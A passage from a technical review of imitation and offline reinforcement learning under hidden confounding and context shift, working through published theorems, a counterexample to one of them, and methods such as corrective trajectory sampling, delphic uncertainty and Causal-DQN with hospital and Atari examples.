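1. If context 1 has probability $q$, the straight policy takes action 1 in a share $q$ of episodes.
2. If context 1 has probability $1-q$, then context 2 has probability $q$. The crossed policy takes action 1 in context 2, so it also takes action 1 in a share $q$ of episodes. The two policies therefore produce the same data.
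3. Let one reward function pay 1 when the action and context have the same number, and let the other pay 1 when they have different numbers. Under the first, the straight policy always earns 1 and the crossed policy always earns 0. Under the second, it is the other way round.

Step 3 holds in each context separately, so the online mix of contexts makes no difference. A learner that picks either policy may get a reward of 0. Mixing the two policies can't fully protect it either. In any context, whatever the learner does, its expected rewards under the two reward functions add up to 1, so it can't guarantee more than 0.5. Acting at random with no data guarantees the same amount, so in this sense the recordings are useless.

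Tennenholtz and colleagues write out the proof for a single state, but the construction also works with many states. Suppose the straight policy takes action 1 in context 1 and action 2 in context 2, whatever the state. If neither the starting state nor the transitions depend on the context, even complete episodes look the same under both explanations. But if the starting state reveals the context, the recordings may show what the expert did in each context.

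The theorem establishes only that such a pair of policies exists, so other experts' data may still be useful. For example, if an expert took the same action in every recorded episode, it took that action in every context that occurred, and the support condition makes the action safe to copy. Stronger assumptions about what is missing can also help. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies learners whose data contain measurement errors and gives conditions under which they can recover the target policy without rewards or expert queries. In tests on partly simulated hospital data, its method handled distribution shift better than behavioural cloning.

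Tennenholtz and colleagues place imitation problems on a spectrum. At the hard end, which Theorem 2 describes, the context can affect the reward but not the transitions. At the other end, it affects the transitions but not the reward. When the context affects the transitions, the recordings contain clues to it. In a gridworld, for example, an agent that tries to move right and stays where it is has probably hit a wall. Effects on the reward leave no such clues, because the recordings omit the reward.

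### Rewards that don't depend on the context

The easy end covers many practical problems. *A Bayesian Solution to the Imitation Gap* (2024) also assumes that the reward is the same in every context and gives the example of a car turning at a junction in summer and in winter. The season changes how the car responds but not where it should go. (In that paper, unlike here, the imitator can't observe the context.)

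Theorem 3 claims that if the reward doesn't depend on the context and the support condition holds, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal online. The proof in the 2021 preprint takes a policy $\pi_0$ from the set and shows that

$$v_o(\pi_0) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_0}_{\rho_o}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = v_e(\pi^*) = \max_\pi v_e(\pi)$$

Each of these equalities is correct. They show that the online value of $\pi_0$ equals the value the expert achieved in the data, which was the best possible there. The proof then concludes that $\pi_0$ maximises $v_e$. This does not follow, because the calculation gives the value of $\pi_0$ under the online frequencies, $v_o(\pi_0)$, and $v_e(\pi_0)$ may be lower. The remaining step is sound, because a policy that is optimal under $\rho_e$ is optimal in every context that occurs in the data, and hence online too.

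A small counterexample, worked out independently of the paper, shows that the gap matters. An agent chooses left or right once and ends in a winning state (reward 1) or a losing state (reward 0). In contexts 1 and 2, left leads to the winning state and right to the losing state. In context 3, both lead to the losing state. The reward depends only on the state, as the theorem requires.

| Context | Frequency in the data | Expert's choice | Frequency online | Another policy's choice |
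|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | Left, wins | 1/2 | Left, wins |
| 2 | 1/4 | Left, wins | 1/4 | Right, loses |
| 3 | 1/2 | Right, loses | 1/4 | Right, loses |

The expert is optimal, since nothing it could do in context 3 would win. In its data, it goes left and wins in half the episodes, and goes right and loses in the other half. The other policy produces the same pattern online, so it belongs to the ambiguity set. But it wins only half the time, while going left in contexts 1 and 2 would win three quarters of the time, so Theorem 3 is false as stated.

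This happens because the online contexts are easier. Half of the expert's episodes were impossible to win, compared with a quarter of those online. To match the expert's success rate, the learner has to lose episodes it could have won.

The equalities in the proof also show how much a matching policy loses. Its online value equals the best value under the data's frequencies, so it falls short of the best online value by

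$$\max_\pi v_o(\pi) - \max_\pi v_e(\pi)$$

If we count only whether an episode is won, this difference is $3/4 - 1/2 = 1/4$ in the counterexample. The theorem holds whenever the difference is zero, which happens if the best achievable value is the same in every context, or just has the same average under both distributions. If the online contexts are harder on average, no policy can match the data, and the ambiguity set is empty.

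The counterexample applies only to policies that match the data, so it doesn't show that imitation is impossible. The learner knows the transitions, so it knows that the expert could have reached the losing state in any context. The expert sometimes reached the winning state instead, so if the expert is optimal, the winning state must be at least as valuable. The learner can then go left in contexts 1 and 2 without risk. This requires inferring something about the reward from the assumption that the expert is optimal, which plain matching doesn't do.

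The work appeared at ICLR 2022. The conference abstract still contains the claim of "possibility and impossibility results" for arbitrary shifts and no mention of a correction.

### Rewards that depend on the context a little

Theorem 6, in the appendix of the preprint, extends the claim to rewards that are nearly the same in every context. Suppose that in context $c$ the reward differs by at most $\epsilon(c)$ from some reward $r_0(s,a)$ that ignores the context. The theorem states that any policy in the ambiguity set falls short of the best online value by at most

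$$\epsilon_{oe} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho_o}[\epsilon(c)] + \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \rho_e}[\epsilon(c)]$$

If the reward never differs from $r_0$ by more than 0.05, for example, the loss would be at most 0.1.

The same counterexample refutes this theorem. Its reward does not depend on the context, so $\epsilon_{oe} = 0$ and the theorem implies no loss, but the matching policy wins only half of all episodes when it could have won three quarters. The proof has the same flaw as before, since its last step uses the expert's value under $\rho_e$ where the theorem requires the value under $\rho_o$.

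The rest of the argument is valid and supports a weaker bound, in which the loss is at most $\epsilon_{oe}$ plus the difference between the best achievable values online and in the data. If these values are equal, the original bound holds. Both theorems are also correct when $\rho_e = \rho_o$, because confusing the two sets of frequencies then makes no difference.

### Limits on the shift

Theorem 2 allows any difference between $\rho_e$ and $\rho_o$. In practice, someone may know that the difference is small. Tennenholtz and colleagues express this with a number $\Gamma \ge 1$ that limits how far the odds of each context can change:

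$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\rho_o(c)\,/\,(1-\rho_o(c))}{\rho_e(c)\,/\,(1-\rho_e(c))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, the two distributions are identical. If a context makes up 70% of the data but 60% of episodes online, its odds fall from 2.33 to 1.5, so $\Gamma$ must be at least 1.56.

Theorem 5 shows that the share of each state-action pair under the expert's policy can then differ by at most $\Gamma - 1$ between the data and the online environment. The learner can therefore accept every deterministic policy that matches the data within this tolerance, and the expert's policy will be among them. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose running their search algorithm for a limited number of rounds, with random noise of this size added to the data, and choosing a robust policy from those it finds.

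The tolerance is often too wide to be useful. In the three-state example with a change from 70% to 60%, it is 0.56. The share of time that the expert's policy spends in B falls from 0.63 to 0.54, a difference well within the tolerance. But the reversed policy's online share of 0.36 is also close enough to 0.63 to pass, as is the 0.90 of the policy that always goes to B. Of the four policies, the test excludes only the one that always goes to C. Once $\Gamma$ reaches 2, for example because a context grows from half of all episodes to two thirds, the tolerance is 1 and the test excludes practically nothing, since shares can't differ by more than 1.

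Limiting the frequencies directly would work better in this example. If only 10% of episodes change context, no share can change by more than 0.1. With that tolerance, only the expert's policy remains. But this depends on one context being clearly more common in both the demonstrations and deployment. If that context's frequency fell from 55% to 45%, the reversed policy would match the data perfectly, and a tolerance of 0.1 would allow both policies.

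A limit on the shift can also help a learner work out the context of a recorded episode. Suppose there are two contexts, and seeing a particular episode online would make one of them 95% certain, or 19 times as likely as the other. If $\Gamma = 2$, the change in frequencies can at most halve these odds, so the same episode in the data still makes that context at least 90% certain. But an episode's probability in each context depends partly on the expert's policy, which the learner doesn't know. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore require the contexts to be recognisable under every remaining candidate policy, a condition the learner can check online. They leave the idea for future work.

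### A recommender system without rewards

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the effect of a shift in the distribution of hidden contexts with RecSim, a simulator in which a program repeatedly recommends documents to a user. The context consisted of 20 numbers describing the user, including their interests. The imitator had 100 episodes from an optimal expert and received no reward. The expert had seen the 20 numbers, but the data omitted them.

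In the expert's data, the averages of these 20 numbers rose steadily from about 0.27 for the first to about 0.71 for the last. A shift parameter $\beta$ changed this pattern online. At $\beta = 0$, users came from the same distribution as in the data. At $\beta = 0.5$, all 20 numbers had the same average, about 0.59. At $\beta = 1$, the pattern was exactly reversed, so the first number had the highest average.

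Without a shift, the imitator reached an optimal score. Its performance fell as $\beta$ grew, and at $\beta = 1$ it learned a catastrophic policy. This policy still looked optimal under the imitator's training objective, so a developer who monitored only how well the imitator matched the expert would not have noticed the failure.

The result at $\beta = 0$ may seem surprising, because Theorem 1 allows harmful policies to match the data even without a shift. A likely explanation is that the 20 numbers had different distributions. Similarly, in the three-state example, a 70/30 split identifies the expert's policy if the split is the same online, and only an even split allows the reversal. Moving from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = 1$ resembles changing the split from 70/30 to 30/70, which makes the worst policy the one that best matches the data.

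The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a larger problem than the one in the proof, but not how common such failures are. Tennenholtz and colleagues chose these distributions to study severe shifts, and they caution that neither these nor RecSim's original uniform distribution is necessarily realistic. An exact reversal of users' characteristics is also close to the worst case for an imitator that matches averages. In the same paper, Tennenholtz and colleagues propose a correction for unknown shifts, corrective trajectory sampling, but it needs a reward signal from the online environment.

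### Four rooms with different walls

The second test used the 15-by-15 grid with the goal and the mine, where the data contain only the expert's positions and moves. Tennenholtz and colleagues changed how often each wall layout occurred but kept the distributions of the goal and the mine the same.

Over five runs, the imitator did about equally well with and without the shift. The absence of the walls from the data did no harm, even though they are essential for finding a route, because the imitator could see them online and the data were still informative about which positions the expert tried to reach.

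Tennenholtz and colleagues present this as support for Theorem 3, but it fits the theorem only loosely, because the reward in this grid depends on the context through the positions of the goal and the mine. The test shows that a shift in one part of the context can be harmless if that part affects only the transitions.

The test was also unlikely to expose the flaw in the proof. If the agent can reach the goal in every layout, a good policy earns nearly the same reward in all of them, with small differences for longer routes. This is close to the condition under which the theorem is true. A test of the theorem as stated would need some layouts where walls cut the agent off from the goal, and these would have to be more common in the expert's data than online. To match the data, an imitator would then have to stay away from the goal in some episodes where it could have reached it.

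## 2021 to 2026: reinforcement learning from confounded data

In the three-state example, recordings alone don't show whether the agent should go to B in context 1 or in context 2. A learner that receives rewards can find out by going to B once in each context. In larger problems, rewards may be so rare that a learner acting at random hardly ever finds one. An expert's recordings could then show it where to look, even if they omit the context. But the learner has to use them without copying the expert's mix of contexts.

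### Why a penalty for departing from the expert misleads

A common way to combine rewards with demonstrations is to penalise the learner for behaving differently from the expert. Tennenholtz and colleagues write this as

$$\max_\pi\; \left[\,v_o(\pi) - \lambda\, D\!\left(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o},\; d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}\right)\right]$$

Here $v_o(\pi)$ is the policy's value online, $D$ measures how far apart two state-action distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the contexts have the same distribution online as in the data, the expert's policy gets the highest reward and no penalty, so it is an optimal solution to the problem.

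In the earlier case, context 1 falls from 70% of the expert's episodes to 30% online. Suppose each episode that ends in the right state earns a reward of 1, $D$ is the total variation distance, and $\lambda = 2$. The expert's policy ends in B in 30% of online episodes, compared with 70% in the data, so its penalty is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ and its total is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

The learner can get a higher total by going to B in every episode of context 1 and in four sevenths of the episodes of context 2. It then ends in B 70% of the time and incurs no penalty, but it is right in only 60% of episodes. Its total of 0.6 is the highest possible. The penalty therefore reduces the learner's reward by 40%, even though the learner can observe both the context and the reward. With $\lambda$ below 1, the expert's policy would have the highest total, but the data would also have less influence.

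### Corrective trajectory sampling

Tennenholtz and colleagues' solution is to treat the mix of contexts in the comparison as another unknown:

$$\max_\pi\; \left[\,v_o(\pi) - \lambda \min_{\rho_s} D\!\left(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o},\; d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_s}\right)\right]$$

The method now compares the learner with the expert under whichever context distribution $\rho_s$ makes the two most alike. If every online context also occurred in the data, $\rho_s$ can equal $\rho_o$, and the expert's policy again gets the highest reward with no penalty, however large the shift.

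The recordings don't contain the contexts, so the learner can't reweight them directly. But each recorded episode took place in a single context, so changing the mix of contexts amounts to giving some episodes more weight and others less. Corrective trajectory sampling searches for such weights. It weights whole trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in each episode, because weighting each step separately could join the start of one episode to the end of another.

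Suppose the data contain ten trajectories, of which seven end in B and three in C, and the learner's current policy ends in each half the time. Each trajectory starts with a weight of 1/10. The method gives a weight of 1/14 to each of those that end in B and 1/6 to each of those that end in C:

$$7 \times \tfrac{1}{14} = \tfrac12, \qquad 3 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac12$$

The reweighted data now match the learner's behaviour, so the penalty is zero.

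The learner may still have the wrong policy. If the contexts are equally common online, the reversed policy matches the reweighted data as well as the expert's policy does. In this small example, the weights can reproduce any split between B and C, so the penalty is zero for any policy that goes to one of them, and only the reward distinguishes good policies from bad ones. The data would be more useful if the agent could also go to a hundred other states that the expert never visited. No weighting of the expert's trajectories would match a policy that went to those states, so the penalty would push the learner back towards B and C.

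Weighting trajectories is also more flexible than changing the mix of contexts. Even with only one context, the weights can single out expert episodes that went badly by chance. A learner that does badly may then still match the weighted data, which is another reason it needs the reward.

The practical algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy in the environment.
2. An optimiser searches for the trajectory weights that make the expert data most similar to these runs.
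3. A neural network learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the reweighted expert pairs.
4. The learner subtracts the network's output from the reward, so that it earns less for behaviour that the expert data don't contain.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here PPO, improves the policy on this adjusted reward.

### What Theorem 4 guarantees

Theorem 4 covers a version of the algorithm that estimates the state-action distributions directly. Suppose that in round $k$, the reinforcement learning step comes within $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best result for that round's adjusted reward. The algorithm then reaches a total within $\epsilon$ of the best possible after on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

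Such a policy also earns a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best. The best possible total is the expert's reward, since the expert's policy incurs no penalty. The penalty is never negative, so any policy whose total is within $\epsilon$ of the best must have a reward at least as large as that total.

The theorem guarantees that confounded expert data needn't lead the learner to a worse policy in the end. It doesn't show that the data speed up learning. With enough practice, a learner that ignored the data could also find the best policy from rewards alone. Tennenholtz and colleagues test learning speed by experiment and leave the theory of it to future work.

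### Care robots and recommendations with a reward

The experiments used four simulated tasks in which a robot feeds, dresses, bathes or gives a drink to a disabled person. The context included the person's gender, body size, impairment and preferences about how fast and firmly the robot should touch them. The expert learned from a reward that included the distance to the goal, such as the distance from spoon to mouth. The learner's reward left this distance out, which made it much sparser.

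A parameter $\beta$ set the chance that a patient in the expert data came from a shifted distribution. In one such distribution, 70% of patients had a tremor, compared with 20% online. The experiment used $\beta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.8$, which would make the share of patients with a tremor in the expert data 35% and 60%, respectively.

Over five runs of each setting, the learner did better with the expert data than without them in all four tasks, even when it used them without correction. The shift still strongly affected success in feeding, drinking and dressing, where the robot has to reach a mouth or a hand whose position depends on the patient's body and movements. Correcting for the shift could improve the results considerably.

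Although the penalty can mislead, the uncorrected data probably helped because much of what the expert did was useful for every patient, such as bringing the spoon near the face, and the learner could use the reward to correct the rest. The expert had also trained on a more informative reward than the learner received, so its recordings contained guidance that the learner couldn't easily get by itself. This gives any method that uses the recordings an advantage over one that doesn't.

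Tennenholtz and colleagues also returned to the RecSim recommender system, where an imitator trained without rewards had learned a catastrophic policy under a strong shift. When the agent received rewards online, the same kind of confounded data improved its learning.

### When the learner has only logged rewards

A hospital may not allow a learner to try out treatments. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. A hidden variable can distort the rewards too, so having them doesn't necessarily make up for not knowing the expert's reasons.

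Suppose patients recover with these probabilities:

| | Severe illness | Mild illness |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Untreated | 0.3 | 0.95 |

The doctors treat only severely ill patients, and the log doesn't record severity. In the log, 50% of treated patients recovered, compared with 95% of untreated ones. A learner that attributed this difference to the treatment would stop treating anyone.

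If half the patients are severe, this is a mistake. Treating everyone would cure $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.7$ of them, and treating no one would cure $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.625$. Treatment looks worse in the log because the doctors gave it to the patients least likely to recover.

A randomised trial in this hospital would remove the confounding and show that treating everyone is better. But suppose the learner then applies that policy in a second hospital, where only a tenth of patients are severe. There, treating everyone cures 0.86 of them and treating no one cures 0.885. The trial's result was correct for the first hospital and wrong for the second. (The two policies are equally good when a fifth of patients are severe.)

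Confounding and shift are thus separate errors, and correcting one doesn't correct the other. In this example they work in opposite directions. A learner that used the raw log without correction would choose the better policy in the second hospital, but only by accident, and it would predict that 95% of patients recover instead of 88.5%.

### Bounds from sensitivity models

Without a trial, the learner can ask how wrong the log could be. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, do this by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the recorded choices. Let $\pi_b(a|s,u)$ be the probability that the doctors chose action $a$ in state $s$ when the hidden variable was $u$, and let $\pi_b(a|s)$ be the average rate that appears in the log. In the form that Kallus and Zhou (2020) use in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement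 Learning*, the assumption is

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a|s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a|s,u))}{\pi_b(a|s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a|s))} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

They call the limit $\Gamma$, but this report uses $\Lambda$ because $\Gamma$ already stands for the limit on context shift. If $\Lambda = 1$, the hidden variable had no influence on the choices.

If doctors treat every severe patient and no mild ones, no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough. Suppose instead that they treat 75% of severe patients and 25% of mild ones, and that half the patients are severe. The overall treatment rate is then 50%, or odds of 1, and the odds for severe patients are 3, so the true $\Lambda$ is 3.

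Out of every 100 patients, the doctors treat 50, of whom 30 recover and 20 don't. If $\Lambda = 3$, each patient had between a 25% and a 75% chance of treatment, so each treated patient stands for between 4/3 and 4 patients of the same kind. The most favourable estimate for treating everyone lets the 20 who didn't recover stand for as few patients as possible, which is about 27. The other 73 would then recover. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

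| Assumed $\Lambda$ | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.788 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.734 to 0.823 |
| 3 | 0.400 to 0.733 | 0.575 to 0.858 |
| True values | 0.700 | 0.625 |

With $\Lambda = 3$, both ranges contain the true values, but they overlap too much for the learner to tell from the log which policy is better. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, the ranges don't overlap, and the learner would conclude that no one should be treated. That conclusion is false because the assumed limit is wrong, and the learner would reach it with any limit below about 1.9.

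*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the usual advice for such ranges, which is to trust the estimate if the range is narrow and to collect data that resolve the confounding if it is wide. As the table shows, this advice is only as reliable as the choice of $\Lambda$, which can't be determined from even a large log.

Kallus and Zhou's 2018 method looks for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over an existing one, assuming the least favourable confounding within the limit. They tested it with data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time, so they could learn a policy from confounded records and check it on patients whose treatment was randomised. With realistic confounding, their method could improve on the existing policy, while policies learned without accounting for the confounding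 did harm.

The 2020 paper extends the bounds to decision problems that continue indefinitely. Later work has refined the estimates for single decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives formulas for the narrowest range that the assumption allows. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best worst-case result as the data grow. But over many steps, the ranges are often still too wide to be useful.

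### Delphic uncertainty

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) measure how much different explanations of the same log disagree, instead of calculating a worst case. Each explanation, which they call a compatible world, specifies a hidden context and how often each of its values occurs, a policy for the people who made the log, and the effects of their actions. Together, these must reproduce the log exactly.

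The log of the doctors who treated only severe patients has at least two such explanations. In one world, all patients are alike, the doctors chose at random, and treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 0.95 to 0.5. In the other, which is the true world, patients have two levels of severity. Treating everyone has a value of 0.5 in the first world and 0.7 in the second, while treating no one has a value of 0.95 in the first and 0.625 in the second.

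An action's delphic uncertainty is the variance of its value between worlds. Pace and colleagues show that the total variance of a value estimate is the sum of delphic uncertainty, variance from chance in the environment, and variance from a lack of data. EDE, the exploration method tested on Procgen, separates only the last two. Delphic uncertainty remains even with unlimited data and no chance events.

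Their algorithm lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_w\!\left[Q_w(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q_w$ is the value in world $w$. With the two worlds above, the variance is about 0.026 for no treatment and 0.01 for treatment. The raw log gives values of 0.95 and 0.5 respectively, so treatment scores higher after the penalty once $\lambda$ exceeds about 27. The log contains no evidence that this is the right value for $\lambda$, and a different set of worlds would give different variances.

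In practice, Pace and colleagues train several neural networks on the same log, each with its own model of the hidden context, and vary the networks' designs to get different explanations of the data. They don't search every explanation that fits the data, so the disagreement between the networks doesn't bound the possible error. Pace and colleagues add the penalty to Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a version of Q-learning that gives lower values to actions that are rare in the data.

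They first tested the method in a simulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy that produced the data had access to each patient's diabetes status, but the log omitted it. More data didn't reduce the delphic uncertainty, and stronger confounding increased it. This uncertainty was highest for drugs that raise blood pressure, the only treatment whose effects depended on diabetes in this simulation. The algorithm's advantage over other methods grew as the confounding got stronger.

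A second test used records from more than 33,000 intensive care stays. Pace and colleagues removed up to 14 variables, such as age or a diagnosis, before training. They then estimated how well each policy would treat patients, using the removed variables to correct the estimate. They measured confounding strength as the largest factor by which an action's probability differed between two values of the hidden variables.

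| Variables removed | Confounding strength | Behavioural cloning | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way. The penalty helped when the missing variables had strongly influenced the doctors, but otherwise made little difference. Behavioural cloning also matched or beat CQL when the confounding was strongest, because it ignores the misleading rewards. Six clinicians who compared the policies' actions without knowing which policy had produced them supported the ranking under confounding.

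These scores are estimated from records, not measured in treated patients. The correction covers only the variables that Pace and colleagues removed themselves, but doctors in intensive care act on much that no record contains. The method also isn't designed for a change in the mix of patients. Pace and colleagues describe this covariate shift, which Tennenholtz and colleagues study, as a complementary problem.

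### Worst-case values in deep reinforcement learning

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, return to worst-case bounds but assume no limit on the confounding. In their version of Pong, a skilled demonstrator sees the whole screen, but the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator plays the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look more effective in the data than they are.

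Let $P(a|s)$ be how often the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$, as the learner sees it, and let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest possible reward. Li and colleagues prove that the best achievable value of an action is at least

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a|s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right] + \left(1-P(a|s)\right)\left[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

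The first part of the formula covers cases where the demonstrator took the action, and the data include what followed. In the remaining cases, the demonstrator chose another action, perhaps for a hidden reason, so the formula assumes the lowest reward and the worst next state.

In the hospital where half the patients are severe and the doctors treat only those, the guaranteed recovery rate is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for treating everyone and $0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$ for treating no one. A learner that maximises the guarantee will therefore treat no one. The actual recovery rate will be 0.625, which is above the guarantee but below the 0.7 that treating everyone would achieve. The bound keeps the learner from overestimating the recovery rate, but it doesn't ensure that the learner picks the better action.

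Li and colleagues' algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a neural network to estimate this bound. For each recorded step, it applies the usual update to the value of the action taken, and it updates the value of every other action as if that action had led to the worst outcome. To estimate the worst next state, it samples states at random and takes the one with the lowest value.

They tested it on 12 Atari games with part of the screen masked, both in training and in the test. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs. These are five of the games:

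| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN playing the masked game | DQN with the demonstrator's data | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,316.8 | 1,191.6 | 881.8 | 1,747.6 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the 12 games, and the best ordinary DQN averaged 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a gopher, the demonstrator tracked the gopher as it tunnelled. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnel, so it learned to wait near the middle and move when the gopher started to dig its way out, which worked better.

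These results are less general than they look. Li and colleagues chose the masks by finding what the demonstrator looked at. They note that neither the opponent's position nor the score is necessary for winning at Pong. The nurse example is harder because the patients' pain determines the right action. The proof also assumes that the hidden variable is drawn at random again at each step, whereas a masked opponent's position depends on its position in the previous frame.

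The comparison with DQN may also overstate the effect of confounding. An ordinary DQN that learns from someone else's play can overestimate actions that are rare in the data, even without hidden confounders. Causal-DQN gives such actions low values because $P(a|s)$ is small, which keeps it close to what the demonstrator usually does. Staying close to a skilled demonstrator should help a great deal by itself, but the main results don't include behavioural cloning or CQL, which would help show how much. The DQN that learned by playing the masked games itself usually began to improve only after about three million steps, so its low scores partly reflect the short training time.

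### Using confounded logs to guide online learning

A learner that can collect its own rewards can use the bounds more safely. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, calculate an upper bound on each state's value by assuming the best outcome wherever the data are silent. This bound, $\Phi(s)$, then sets a bonus for each step of online practice:

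$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bonus rewards moves to states that could be valuable. Over a whole run, each $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ cancels against the next step's $-\Phi(s)$, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends on the starting state and not on the policy, so even a bonus computed from a misleading log can't change which policy is best, unlike the fixed penalty in the three-state example. Such a log may still slow the learner down.

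*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) developed the idea for problems with a small number of states and actions. Juliani and colleagues extend it to simulated robots with continuous movements. In one test, the log came from a one-legged robot that observed 11 measurements of its body, and the online learner observed all of them except the angle of the thigh joint. Without a bonus, a standard algorithm missing this angle reached less than half the performance of one that had all 11 measurements. Juliani and colleagues report that learners given their bonus consistently did better than learners given no bonus or bonuses from methods that ignore confounding, including CQL.

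In continuous problems, any exact action has probability zero, so the method approximates the formula by averaging over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the best one, and by considering only nearby next states. The result may therefore no longer be a true upper bound, but the bonus still leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Correcting for confounding and shift together

In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) treat the two errors from the hospital example as separate parts of one problem. Their learner has logs from several places and must choose a policy for another place without practising there.

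In the hospital example, the recovery rates for severe and mild patients are the same everywhere, and only the share of severe patients differs. If one source provides the four recovery rates and another provides the share of severe patients in the new hospital, the learner can combine them, though neither is enough alone. If a tenth of patients are severe, the value of treating everyone is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.86$. Liao and colleagues use causal diagrams to mark which mechanisms differ between places and to determine when sources can be combined this way.

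When no source records the hidden variable, these methods use an instrument or a proxy instead. An instrument influences the treatment and affects recovery only through it, such as which of two equally skilled doctors happens to be on duty. A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden one. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the estimates that fit the data.

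For single decisions and simple linear models, the loss from limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so quadrupling the data halves the loss. This is an advantage over sensitivity bounds, which stay wide however much data there is. However, the learner needs a correct diagram and instruments or proxies that carry enough information about the hidden variable. If the doctor on duty also affects recovery in some other way, the learner will become more certain of a wrong answer as it gets more data.

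## 2022 to 2026: inferring the hidden context or removing its influence

A robot with neither rewards nor pain records may still detect that a patient flinches when it moves quickly, and if it has a memory, it can use this information for the rest of the session. Tennenholtz and colleagues let the imitator observe the context when deployed. An imitator that never observes the context has to infer it from the history, meaning the states and actions so far in the episode. But the history also includes the imitator's own actions, which it can easily misinterpret.

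### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. An imitator that uses the model to act will open a box at random, and the model will then predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

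Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice reveals where the prize is, but the imitator's choice reveals nothing. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ the outcome. The deluded imitator updates its estimate of $\theta$ by

$$P(\theta|a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a|\theta)\,P(o|\theta,a)$$

and the correct update is

$$P(\theta|\mathrm{do}(a),o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o|\theta,a)$$

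The factor $P(a|\theta)$ is the probability that the expert would have chosen $a$. It doesn't belong in the calculation when the imitator chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$.

If the expert never errs and the outcome is clear, finding a frog simply contradicts the deluded imitator's model. With some noise, the imitator can instead repeat its mistake. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, and the agent sees only a signal that is correct 75% of the time. The prize stays where it is, and the agent can keep trying. It opens box 1 twice, and both times the signal indicates a frog. These are the odds it gives to the prize being in box 1:

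| | At the start | After choosing box 1 | After the first "frog" | After a second try and "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting its own choices as evidence | 1:1 | 9:1 | 3:1 | 9:1 |
| Learning only from the signal | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:3 | 1:9 |

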